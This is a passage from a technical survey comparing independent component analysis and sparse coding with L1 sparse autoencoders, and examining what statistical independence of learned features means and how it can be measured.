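$$J(y) \propto \big(E[G(y)] - E[G(\nu)]\big)^2, \qquad G(u) = \log\cosh u$$

where $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian. Near zero $\log\cosh u$ is close to $u^2/2$, and for large values it is close to $|u| - 0.69$, so it is a smooth version of the absolute value. The outlier that added 10 to the average fourth power adds only 0.009 to the average of $G$.

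Let $g = \tanh$ be the derivative of $G$, so that $g'(u) = 1 - \tanh^2 u$. For one unit, the algorithm is:

1. Subtract the mean of the data and whiten it.
2. Choose a random vector $w$ of length 1.
3. Compute $w^+ = E[\tilde{x}\,g(w^\top \tilde{x})] - E[g'(w^\top \tilde{x})]\,w$, with averages over the data as the expectations.
4. Divide $w^+$ by its length to get the new $w$.
5. Return to step 3 until the old and new vectors point along the same line.

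Step 3 comes from Newton's method. An optimum of $E[G(w^\top\tilde{x})]$ among vectors of length 1 satisfies $E[\tilde{x}\,g(w^\top\tilde{x})] - \beta w = 0$ for some number $\beta$. The derivative of the left side is $E[\tilde{x}\tilde{x}^\top g'(w^\top\tilde{x})] - \beta I$, a matrix that would take a lot of computation to invert at every step. Because the data is white, Hyvärinen and Oja approximate it by $(E[g'(w^\top\tilde{x})] - \beta)I$. The Newton step then only requires dividing by a number, and multiplying the result by $\beta - E[g'(w^\top\tilde{x})]$ removes $\beta$ and gives step 3.

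The algorithm's speed is easiest to see with the kurtosis contrast $G(u) = u^4/4$. In terms of the sources, the current projection is $w^\top\tilde{x} = z_1 s_1 + z_2 s_2$. One step replaces each $z_i$ by $\mathrm{kurt}(s_i)\,z_i^3$ before rescaling. The two Laplace sources have equal kurtosis, so each step cubes the ratio $z_2/z_1$. Starting from $z = (0.8, 0.6)$, the ratio goes from 0.75 to 0.42, 0.075 and 0.0004, so three steps isolate the first source, with no step size to tune.

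Several units could converge to the same source, so FastICA decorrelates them after each step. One option is to find the units one at a time and subtract each new $w$'s projections onto the earlier ones. The other is to update the units together and then replace $W$ with $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$, which treats all units equally. Liu and Han use this parallel version with the log-cosh contrast.

### Maximum likelihood and InfoMax

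A statistician might instead assume a density $p_i$ for each source and choose the $W$ that makes the observed data most probable. By the change-of-variables rule, the density of $x$ under the model is $|\det W|\prod_i p_i(w_i^\top x)$. The log-likelihood of one activation is therefore

$$\log|\det W| + \sum_i \log p_i(w_i^\top x)$$

The Bell-Sejnowski objective $h(y)$ is the average of the same expression over the data, with $g_i'$ in place of $p_i$, plus the constant $h(x)$. InfoMax and maximum likelihood therefore choose the same $W$ if $g_i' = p_i$, which means that each output function is the cumulative distribution function of the assumed source density. Hyvärinen and Oja credit this result to Cardoso (1997), among others. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, derives the same equivalence from sparse coding, a method described below.

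Using the logistic function, as Bell and Sejnowski did, thus amounts to assuming that every source has a logistic density. The negative logarithm of that density is $2\log\cosh(u/2)$ plus a constant, so FastICA's log-cosh contrast is the same penalty up to scale.

The equivalence also gives an exact expression for the effect of a wrong density. Let $r_i$ be the true density of $u_i$. Then

$$-h(y) = TC(u) + \sum_i D(r_i \,\|\, p_i)$$

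If every $p_i$ matches the density of its unit, only the total correlation remains. Otherwise the second sum also contributes, so a mismatch can leave the units dependent.

### When the assumed density is wrong

A mismatch can even lead to the worst possible rotation. Suppose the sources are the independent $\pm1$ variables from before, and the model assumes Laplace densities. For white codes, the log-likelihood is a constant minus $\sqrt2\,(|u_1| + |u_2|)$. The sum $|u_1| + |u_2|$ is 2 in every sample for the true sources, but only about 1.41 for the 45-degree mixture, in which one unit is always zero. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the mixture, which has one bit of total correlation, over the true sources, which have none.

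According to Hyvärinen and Oja, the assumed density only has to be right about whether each source is supergaussian or subgaussian, but a mistake about this gives completely wrong results. Speech is strongly supergaussian, which suits the logistic function, and Bell and Sejnowski separated mixtures of up to ten speakers in *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution*. Rare features in a language model are supergaussian too, but by the kurtosis formula, on-off features that are on for between about 21% and 79% of tokens are subgaussian.

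Extended InfoMax chooses between two densities for each unit during training. Lee, Girolami and Sejnowski (1999), in *Independent Component Analysis Using an Extended Infomax Algorithm*, use a Gaussian multiplied by $1/\cosh^2 u$ as the supergaussian density. Their subgaussian density is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at $+1$ and $-1$. The resulting updates differ by one sign:

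$$\Delta W \propto \big(I - K\,E[\tanh(u)u^\top] - E[uu^\top]\big)\,W$$

Here $K$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $k_i = 1$ for supergaussian units and $k_i = -1$ for subgaussian ones. The algorithm sets each entry from the current data:

$$k_i = \mathrm{sign}\Big(E\big[1/\cosh^2 u_i\big]\,E[u_i^2] - E\big[u_i \tanh u_i\big]\Big)$$

For a $\pm1$ source the bracket is $0.42 - 0.76$, so $k_i = -1$, the correct value. For a standard Gaussian the bracket is zero, so the choice of $k_i$ is unstable for nearly Gaussian sources. In one experiment with ten sound recordings, $k_i$ kept changing sign during training for three such sources.

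Lee and colleagues compared the original and extended InfoMax algorithms on a mixture of 20 sources: 16 recordings of music, speech and other sounds, three sources of uniform noise, which is subgaussian, and one of Gaussian noise. The original algorithm separated 14 of them, but not the four noise sources or two pieces of music with low kurtosis (0.79 and 0.46). Extended InfoMax separated all 20. The mixtures were artificial and satisfied the ICA model exactly, with as many mixed signals as sources. Lee and colleagues left open how well the method tolerates a mismatched density when data is limited.

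### Sparse coding and the L1 penalty

Sparse coding describes each input as a sum of a few dictionary directions. It differs from an SAE in having no encoder. Olshausen and Field's algorithm minimises

$$\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(z_i)$$

in two nested stages. For each input, it searches for the best code $z$ with the dictionary fixed, and then it adjusts the dictionary to reduce the error that remains. The choices of $S$ that they tried include $|z_i|$, which gives the SAE loss, and $\log(1 + z_i^2)$. On photographs the algorithm learned localised, oriented patterns.

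Olshausen showed that this loss is the negative logarithm of a probability. Suppose each $z_i$ has the Laplace density $\tfrac{\beta}{2}e^{-\beta|z_i|}$, and $x$ is $W_{\text{dec}}\,z$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Then

$$-\log p(x, z) = \frac{\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \beta\,\lVert z\rVert_1 + \text{constant}$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives squared error plus an L1 penalty, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. The L1 penalty comes from the negative log of a Laplace prior, and the $z$ that minimizes this loss is the most probable code for the input. For sources with variance 1, $\beta = \sqrt2$, so a noise variance of 0.1 corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.28$. SAE researchers try to avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, but under this prior the most probable code is shrunk toward zero when the data is noisy.

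Learning the dictionary by maximum likelihood is harder, because the probability of $x$ sums over every code that could have produced it:

$$p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

When $W_{\text{dec}}$ is square and invertible and the noise goes to zero, only one code remains possible, $z = W_{\text{dec}}^{-1}x$. With $W = W_{\text{dec}}^{-1}$, the logarithm of the integral becomes

$$\log p(x) = \log|\det W| - \beta\sum_i |w_i^\top x| + \text{constant}$$

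This is the ICA log-likelihood with Laplace densities, so complete, noiseless sparse coding has the same model and likelihood as ICA.

The sparse coding loss approximates that likelihood by replacing the integral with the value of $p(x, z)$ at the best code, which loses the determinant. Without noise, the loss reduces to the average of $\lVert Wx\rVert_1$, which $W = 0$ would minimise. Olshausen and Field therefore fixed the lengths of the dictionary directions, as SAE researchers do, and Olshausen admits that this is "rather ad hoc by comparison". Fixing the lengths doesn't reproduce $\log|\det W|$, which also depends on the angles between directions. The two methods coincide exactly if the data is white and $W$ must be a rotation, because then the determinant is constant.

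Replacing the integral also makes it hard to learn the prior. Olshausen warns that fitting $\beta$ to the data may favour a nearly flat prior, since such a prior permits perfect reconstruction of every input. An SAE has the same problem, because minimising the loss over $\lambda$ as well as the weights would set $\lambda$ to zero. ICA avoids this problem by computing the integral exactly.

A single Laplace density may also be the wrong shape for a feature that is usually absent but takes a wide range of values when present. *Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior* instead uses a mixture of two or three Gaussians as the prior on each coefficient, with a discrete variable that determines which one applies.

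### More units than dimensions

The main advantage of sparse coding over ICA is that it allows superposition. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, study dictionaries with more directions than the input has dimensions, so the directions overlap and are linearly dependent. Infinitely many codes then reconstruct each input, and the prior determines which is best. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) describe such models as ICA with noise and overcompleteness added.

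When ICA is overcomplete, with $m > d$ units, $W$ is not square, so $\log|\det W|$ is undefined. The usual alternative, requiring $WW^\top = I$ on white data, is also impossible, because at most $d$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can be mutually perpendicular. Overcomplete ICA therefore needs another way to keep the units from shrinking to zero or becoming duplicates.

In 2011, Le, Karpenko and colleagues, in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, proposed using reconstruction error. Reconstruction ICA minimises

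$$\gamma\,E\,\lVert W^\top W x - x\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} E\big[G(w_j^\top x)\big]$$

where $G$ is a smooth L1 penalty such as log-cosh, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the reconstruction term. The first term is the error of a linear autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode. On white data it has a simple form:

$$E\,\lVert (W^\top W - I)x\rVert_2^2 = \lVert W^\top W - I\rVert_F^2 = \lVert WW^\top - I\rVert_F^2 + d - m$$

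The last step holds because $W^\top W$ and $WW^\top$ have the same Frobenius norm and the same trace. On white data, $WW^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the units, so the reconstruction error is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between units plus a penalty on variances that differ from 1. These two terms are close to the decorrelation and variance terms of the previous section. If $m \le d$ and $\gamma$ grows without limit, the penalty becomes the constraint $WW^\top = I$, and the method becomes ordinary ICA.

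When $m > d$, reconstruction is a weaker safeguard than the determinant because it only requires $W^\top W = I$, which a code with useless units can satisfy. For example, in two dimensions, four units with weight vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0,0)$ reconstruct perfectly. Le and colleagues note this problem and constrain the lengths of the weight vectors to prevent it.

Duplicates can remain even when the vectors have equal lengths. Four vectors of length $1/\sqrt2$ can either point two along each axis or be spread evenly at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Both arrangements reconstruct the data perfectly. If the data consists of two independent Laplace sources along the axes, the average L1 norm is 2.00 for the duplicates and 2.06 for the spread arrangement, so the full loss is lower for the duplicates.

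Le and colleagues found that reconstruction reduced duplication among units. In one type of image network, each unit receives input from a small patch. Earlier training had enforced orthogonality only among units with the same patch, and units with neighbouring patches often learned the same edge. Replacing the local constraint with a reconstruction term for the whole image spread the edge detectors more evenly. With reconstruction, learning six times as many units as dimensions from 20,000 small image patches took about an hour, compared with two days for an earlier overcomplete version of ICA.

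Reconstruction ICA becomes an ordinary sparse autoencoder with the addition of biases, a nonlinearity and a separate decoder.

### ICA and the L1 sparse autoencoder compared

The correspondence between the two methods, term by term, is as follows:

| | ICA | SAE with an L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | $m = d$ | usually $m > d$ |
| Encoder | linear, $u = Wx$ | linear map with biases, then ReLU |
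| Decoder | $W^{-1}$, determined by the encoder | $W_{\text{dec}}$, with its own weights |
| Reconstruction | exact | approximate, with squared error in the loss |
| Sparsity term | $-\sum_i \log p_i(u_i)$, or $\sqrt2\sum_i \lvert u_i\rvert$ for Laplace sources | $\lambda\sum_i z_i$ |
| Safeguard against shrinking and copying | $\log\lvert\det W\rvert$, or $WW^\top = I$ on white data | reconstruction error and dictionary directions of length 1 |
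| Unit values | positive or negative, rarely exactly zero | zero or positive, mostly exactly zero |

The sparsity terms in ICA and SAEs have the same origin, but only ICA combines its term with a determinant that makes the sum a likelihood. An SAE's L1 term depends on each unit's average value separately, so any pressure towards independence must come indirectly, through reconstruction. Trained SAEs still resemble ICA. Liu and Han found that the decoder directions of public SAEs are much more non-Gaussian than random directions, although the SAE loss has no term for non-Gaussianity.

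The encoders differ more, because sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for each input, whereas an SAE trains one encoder to produce a good code for any input in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised inference. It does not make the codes worse in ICA, where the exact code is a linear function of the input, but it usually does when the code is overcomplete.

Even with a perfect dictionary and no noise, a linear layer followed by a ReLU cannot always recover the sources for every input. For example, three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, satisfy $a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 0$. If the sources are never negative and at most two are active at once, every input has exactly one valid code, and minimising the L1 norm for that input finds it. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top x + b)$ to return the strength of the first source needs $w^\top a_1 = 1$, $w^\top a_2 = 0$ and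 $b = 0$ to be right when sources 1 and 2 are active. It also needs $w^\top a_3 = 0$ to be right when sources 1 and 3 are active. But because the three directions add up to zero, these conditions would make $w^\top a_1$ zero as well, which contradicts $w^\top a_1 = 1$.

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for on-off sources with Gaussian noise. If a unit's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to another unit's direction, no function of a single weighted sum of the input can give the exact probability, for every input, that the unit's source is on. However, a better encoder may not be enough. Vafaii and colleagues say per-input optimisation has had mixed results on language models, and they cite experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues in which it failed to close the gap in feature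 recovery when the dictionary came from an ordinary SAE.

The ReLU also changes the prior. It allows only non-negative values, so the Laplace density becomes the exponential density $\beta e^{-\beta z}$, and the sign of each unit is no longer arbitrary. An ICA component can have unrelated meanings at its two ends, so Liu and Han inspect the positive and negative sides when they label one. The simplest case is the one-number network from earlier, which stores two rare features as $x = s_1 - s_2$. ICA can find only one component there, with one feature on each side, while an SAE can represent each feature with its own unit by using two opposite directions.

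## What it means for learned features to be statistically independent

Independence is the central assumption of ICA. Researchers also describe SAE units and features as independent, but they use the word for several different properties, and a code can have one without the others.

### From zero correlation to joint independence

Zero correlation between two units constrains only the average of their product. Suppose two signals have independent random signs but share a random scale:

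$$z_1 = r\,e_1, \qquad z_2 = r\,e_2$$

Let $z_1 = r e_1$ and $z_2 = r e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $r$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and all three are independent. The covariance of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is $E[r^2]\,E[e_1]\,E[e_2] = 0$. Yet $|z_1|$ and $|z_2|$ both equal $r$, so either signal determines $r$, and their mutual information is 1 bit. The dependence also appears in the squared signals. After scaling each signal to variance 1, the average of $z_1^2 z_2^2$ is 1.64, while for independent signals it would be 1. Activations whose overall length varies from token to token could create this kind of dependence in every pair of units.

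Pairwise independence rules out such cases but allows dependence among three or more units. Let $A$ and $B$ be independent units, each on for half of the tokens, and let $C$ be on when exactly one of them is on. Any two of the three units are independent, but any two also determine the third. The individual entropies sum to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit and the three units are not jointly independent. Oursland's loss weights its squared-correlation penalty by $\lambda_{\text{tc}}$, a symbol that suggests total correlation, but the penalty is zero in both examples.

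In the ICA model, if no source is Gaussian, linear outputs that are pairwise independent are also jointly independent. By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, a source that contributes to two independent linear outputs must be Gaussian, so each non-Gaussian source can contribute to only one output. Real activations may not follow this model, so pairwise independence may not be enough for them.

### On/off events and magnitudes

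An SAE unit is zero on most tokens, so its value has two parts: whether the unit is on, and how large the value is if it is. Ordinary differential entropy cannot describe such a variable, because it has no density at zero. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, train image networks whose outputs are sparse and non-negative. For the distribution they aim at, they use a generalised entropy with one term for each part:

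$$H(b_i) + p_i\,h(a_i)$$

where $b_i$ records whether unit $i$ is on, $p_i$ is the probability that it is, and $a_i$ is its magnitude when on. They show that total correlation is still the sum of the units' separate entropies minus the joint entropy when both use this definition.

Mutual information splits in a similar way. If neither unit's magnitude carries information about whether the other is on, then

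$$I(z_1;z_2) = I(b_1;b_2) + P(\text{both on})\; I(a_1;a_2 \mid \text{both on})$$

For rare units, the first term usually matters much more. Suppose two units are each on for 1% of tokens, independently of each other, but whenever both are on they have the same magnitude, which takes one of eight equally likely values. Both are on for only 0.01% of tokens, so the shared magnitude contributes just 0.0003 bits of mutual information. If the units instead always come on together but have independent magnitudes, the mutual information is 0.081 bits, about 270 times as much.

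For the on/off events of two units, zero correlation is equivalent to independence, because the covariance is $P(\text{both on}) - p_1 p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that each unit is on. However, correlation and mutual information are both insensitive to mutual exclusion between rare units. Two units that are each on for 1% of tokens and never coincide have a correlation of only −0.01 and mutual information of 0.00015 bits. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) similarly note in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that sparse patterns of brain activity with little overlap are always "nearly independent" in a loose sense. A low dependence score for two rare units is therefore weak evidence of whether they are unrelated or exclude each other.

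### Across the corpus or given the context

Whether two units are independent also depends on which tokens a researcher measures. Suppose half of all tokens in a corpus are computer code, and two units are independent within code, where each is on for 20% of tokens, and are always off elsewhere. Over the whole corpus, each unit is on for 10% of tokens, and both are on for 2%, twice as many as independence would predict. Their correlation is 0.11 over the corpus and zero within code. Conditioning can also create dependence. In the three-unit example, $A$ and $B$ are independent, but once $C$ is known, each determines the other.

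A further question is whether the code at one token is independent of the code at earlier tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that the SAE loss adds up separate terms for each token. Read as the negative logarithm of a probability, with $R$ as the sparsity penalty, it implies the prior

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

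where $z_t$ is now the whole code at position $t$. This prior makes the codes at different positions independent and gives the number of active units the same distribution everywhere. Activations in the two language models that Lubana and colleagues studied behave differently. The estimated number of dimensions that the activations occupy grows with position in the text, and the preceding 500 activations can account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of that share would arise by chance, since 500 vectors span a large subspace, but the correlation between activations at nearby positions is also strong. Their alternative method splits each activation into a part predictable from context and a new part, and it assumes independence over time only for the new part.

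An independent prior does not force the learned code to be independent over time. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines SAEs trained without a temporal term and finds that, after a unit becomes active, the signal along its dictionary direction fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Earlier unit values also help reconstruct later activations, but not when those values come from shuffled documents.

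### Sources and encoder outputs

The same gap exists between units at a single token, because the sources a method assumes and the outputs its encoder computes are different variables. For example, the network from the first section stores two features in one number, $x = s_1 - s_2$. The features are independent, and each is on with probability 0.05. The outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ can never both be on, so they are dependent, with a correlation of −0.05. If each feature is on with probability 0.3, the correlation is −0.27.

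Independent outputs also do not prove that the sources were independent. Barlow's rule recoded the dependent units $A$ and $B$ into two exactly independent ones. If $A$ and $B$ were the true sources, the independent code would fail to recover them. A test of independence on an SAE's outputs therefore cannot by itself confirm or refute the assumption that the sources are independent.

### More units than dimensions

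Overcomplete codes raise the question of whether independence is possible at all. As noted earlier, linear scores $u = Wx$ with $m > d$ units cannot even be uncorrelated. The reason is that the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix $R$ add up to $m$, and at most $d$ of them are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all $d$ are equal to $m/d$. Since that sum is also $\lVert R\rVert_F^2$,

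$$\lVert R - I\rVert_F^2 = \lVert R\rVert_F^2 - m \;\ge\; \frac{m^2}{d} - m$$

Dividing by the $m(m-1)$ off-diagonal entries gives a minimum for the mean squared correlation:

$$\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}$$

On white data, the correlation between two scores is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, so this bound also limits how far apart $m$ directions can be. *Continuous Welch bounds with Applications* (2021) traces such limits to Welch's 1974 work.

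This lower bound is small in practice. For $m = 16{,}384$ and $d = 2{,}304$, the squared correlations must sum to at least about 100,000, but there are 268 million of them, so the root-mean-square correlation can be as low as about 0.019. Adding more units raises the bound only slightly, since it never exceeds $1/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.021$. Independent units would show chance correlations of about the same size in a sample of 2,700 tokens.

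However, scores can have low pairwise correlations and still be completely dependent jointly. If the activations vary in all 2,304 dimensions, any 2,304 linearly independent scores determine the other 14,080 exactly, so the total correlation is infinite for continuous data.

Reaching the floor also doesn't guarantee distinct units. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) cites the result that unit vectors reach it exactly when they form a tight frame, meaning they together cover all directions equally. Two copies of each of $d$ perpendicular directions satisfy this condition. In the earlier example of four units in two dimensions, the squared correlations sum to 4 whether the units duplicate the axes or spread out evenly. *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (2016) proves that the global minima of the squared penalty include solutions with duplicated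 units. It proposes alternatives, including the sum of fourth powers, which is 4 for the duplicates and 2 for the even spread.

These limits apply to linear scores. Any number of nonlinear units can in principle be independent, since the binary digits of a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are independent. A single linear layer with a ReLU cannot compute those digits, but it can still go below the lower bound for linear scores.

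### Dependence from top-k selection

A top-k encoder makes its units dependent regardless of the data. If exactly $k$ units are on for every token, the number of active units has zero variance. If the units were independent, that variance would be the sum of their individual variances $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that unit $i$ is on. This sum is zero only if every unit is always on or always off.

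The effect on pairs is tiny. If all units are on equally often, the average correlation between their on/off events is $-1/(m-1)$, or about −0.00006 for 16,384 units. For the whole code, the most varied possibility is that all sets of $k$ units are equally likely, which gives a lower bound on total correlation:

$$TC(b) \;\ge\; m\,H\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\right) - \log_2\binom{m}{k} \;\approx\; \tfrac12\log_2\!\left(2\pi k\left(1-\frac{k}{m}\right)\right)$$

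where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $p$. With $m = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, the bound is 4.3 bits. The separate entropies add up to 604 bits, so top-k forces dependence amounting to less than 1% of them. Trained units may be far more dependent than this, but the selection rule would not be the reason.

The top-k rule has a larger effect on individual tokens. If 16,384 independent sources were each on with probability $64/16{,}384$, the number of active sources would vary around 64 with a standard deviation of about 8. A top-k code with $k = 64$ has to omit some sources when more than 64 are active and add spurious units when fewer are. BatchTopK, one of the SAE types in the study of persistence, instead fixes the total for a batch of tokens, so the number of active units can vary from token to token.

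### Measuring dependence

With enough tokens, we can test whether the on/off events of two units are independent by counting how often the units are on together. Two independent units that are each on for 0.1% of tokens coincide about once per million tokens, so 100 expected coincidences require 100 million tokens. Correlation and mutual information can also rank pairs of units differently. Two units that are always on together, but only for 0.001% of tokens, have a correlation of 1 and mutual information of only 0.0002 bits, while the units $A$ and $B$ from the first section have a correlation of 0.5 and mutual information of 0.189 bits. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (2010) shows that any nontrivial lower bound on mutual information from correlation must account for the variables' individual distributions.

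The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) also detects dependence beyond correlation. For each of two units, it computes how similar every pair of tokens is, then measures whether tokens that are similar on one unit tend to be similar on the other. With a suitable similarity function, such as a Gaussian of the difference in values, its population value is zero only when the units are independent. Kuang and colleagues call total correlation intractable to estimate in high dimensions and use HSIC on pairs of units instead. Their method scored lower than VICReg, which penalises only covariances. A pairwise test would also miss the dependence in the example with $A$, $B$ and $C$.

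Neural estimators can target total correlation directly. *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization* (2026) extends a well-known estimator of mutual information, MINE, using the formula

$$TC(z) = \sup_{T}\Big\{E_{p(z)}\big[T(z)\big] - \ln E_{\prod_i p(z_i)}\big[e^{T(z)}\big]\Big\}$$

which gives total correlation in natural units. $T$ is a function that a network learns. It should be high on real codes and low on codes in which every unit keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. Shuffling each unit's values separately across tokens produces such codes. Any particular $T$ gives a lower bound, apart from sampling error. That suits a method that wants to raise total correlation, as this one does. A method that wants independent units has to lower total correlation, and a small lower bound doesn't show that the true value is small.

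*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that no lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution can exceed the order of $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a version for any Kullback-Leibler divergence, which includes total correlation. With a billion tokens, the lower bound could reach only about 30 bits. In the top-k example, the separate entropies added up to 604 bits. If the total correlation were 100 bits, certifying it would take about $10^{30}$ tokens. An estimate can avoid this limit by making assumptions about the distribution, as the Gaussian formula does, but its accuracy then depends on those assumptions.

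Estimators are also inaccurate for reasons unrelated to the dependence itself. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several types and found that none was best in every case. In one 64-dimensional test, an estimator based on diffusion models recovered 78% of the true mutual information between Gaussian variables. It recovered 39% after an invertible transformation made each variable uniform, which leaves mutual information unchanged. Classifier-based estimators such as MINE failed on raw photographs but were almost exact once the images were compressed to a few numbers.

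A more basic problem is that mutual information can be infinite in networks without noise, as in one case Linsker considered. Hu and Príncipe (2026) ran into this problem in *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis*, where their estimates of the dependence between an autoencoder's input and its code grew without bound. They made the dependence measurable by adding Gaussian noise to the code, but its value then depends on how much noise they assume.

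### Dependence that remains after ICA

ICA returns the least dependent linear units that it can find, which may still be dependent. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, examined what remains in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They applied FastICA to 300-dimensional vectors for about 254,000 words. For each pair of components they computed

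$$E\big[u_i^2 u_j^2\big]$$

the same average of squares that exposed the shared scale above. It equals 1 for independent components of variance 1, although a value of 1 does not prove independence.

Many pairs exceeded 1, and the largest values tended to be between components with related meanings. A component for prepared food (*dishes*, *sauce*, *fried*) scored 1.93 with one for beer and 0.99 with one for people such as statesmen and astronomers. A component about DNA and proteins scored 2.32 with one about acids, and words that belong to both topics, such as *ribose*, made the largest contributions. The six largest contributors account for only about 5% of the excess over 1, so the dependence doesn't come from a few outliers. A scale shared by all components would raise every pair's value, so it would not explain the pattern either.

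To test the relationship more systematically, Oyama and colleagues took the 100 most skewed components and described each by its top five words. They then asked the language model GPT-4o mini whether each component was more closely related to the one with which it had the highest value of the measure or to a random one from the lowest 30%. The model chose the highest-valued component in 69% of 200 comparisons and the random one in 27%. When the fifth-highest component replaced the highest, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%. The measure thus carries semantic information, but it is noisy for individual pairs.

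The result concerns dependence across a vocabulary, where each word counts once regardless of frequency, so dependence across running text could differ. The result still shows that some of the dependence left after ICA reflects relations between meanings, much as the concept of a dog implies the concept of an animal. An objective that removed all of this dependence might have to change what the units represent.

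### Does ICA select for independence or for sparsity?

If the units that ICA finds are often dependent, independence may not explain why the method works. Functional MRI records activity in many small volumes of the brain called voxels. InfoMax and FastICA are popular tools for splitting these recordings into maps of brain activity, with each voxel serving as one sample. Daubechies and colleagues argued that the two algorithms succeed on these recordings because they find sparse maps, and that independence does not explain their success.

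Their simplest tests used pairs of synthetic maps with 10,000 points each. In each map, values inside a rectangular box scatter around 2 and the background scatters around −1. The maps are independent when the overlap makes up the same share of one box as the other box makes up of the whole map. After mixing the two maps, Daubechies and colleagues ran InfoMax with the logistic function and FastICA with a kurtosis contrast:

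- With independent boxes covering 15% and 20% of the map, both algorithms recovered the maps. When the values inside the boxes had half the spread, both failed, although the maps were still independent.
- Moving one of these boxes so that the two no longer overlapped made the maps dependent, and both algorithms then succeeded. A more flexible ICA algorithm, which learned the source densities, did better on the independent maps than on these.
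- With boxes covering 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap.

Three people also watched two flashing wedges on a disc while being scanned. The overlap of the wedges varied between sessions, and one setting made them independent within the disc. Independence had little effect on how well ICA recovered the two activity patterns. Results usually improved when the analysis covered more of the brain, which made the active regions a smaller share of the analyzed area.

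Daubechies and colleagues based their last argument on points that mostly lie along one of two directions. They described the components as both sparse and Gaussian, and ICA cannot separate Gaussian components. InfoMax and FastICA found both directions, so the researchers attributed the result to sparsity.

Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, replied that the tests had misidentified the sources. An ICA source is the whole map, including its background. The maps with medium and large boxes therefore have distributions with two peaks and a kurtosis close to zero, which violates the assumptions of both algorithms. They repeated the test using random mixing matrices and independent sources with the same distributions. They also added two algorithms, InfoMax with a subgaussian density and ICA-EBM,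 which adapts to each source's distribution. The table gives their separation error, which ranges from 0 (perfect separation) to 1. They count values below 0.1 as good.

| Box size | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | InfoMax (supergaussian) | FastICA | InfoMax (subgaussian) | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.950 | 0.039 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.743 | 0.146 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
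| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.924 | 0.310 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.976 | 0.015 |

The sources in every row are independent, so the failures come from a mismatch between the assumed and true densities. (Calhoun and colleagues also list estimates of the mutual information between the sources, which range from 0.07 to 0.09. The true value is zero, so even this two-variable estimate has a visible bias.)

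The reply to the Gaussian argument is decisive because each source in that example is a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which is not itself Gaussian. The two sources had excess kurtosis of 3.1 and 3.5, so both algorithms should separate them.

The very large boxes are a weaker counterexample than Calhoun and colleagues suggest. ICA subtracts the mean and ignores the sign, so a map that is almost all box is much like a map that is almost all background. In both, most values lie near one level and a few lie far from it. Calhoun and colleagues call these sources the least sparse of the four because most points lie inside the box, but they also note that sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

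The two sides stress different parts of the same objective. By the identity in the previous section, InfoMax minimises total correlation plus the mismatch between the units' densities and the assumed ones. The first term favours independence, as Calhoun and colleagues say. With a fixed supergaussian density, the second favours units that are usually near their mean and occasionally far from it, which is roughly what Daubechies and colleagues mean by sparsity. An algorithm that learns the densities can reduce the second term without making the units dependent, which would explain why ICA-EBM succeeded with every box size.

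Calhoun and colleagues did not repeat the brain experiment, so its interpretation remains open. The experiment alone cannot settle the question, because adding inactive voxels also changes the shape of the source distributions and may bring them closer to those the algorithms are designed for.

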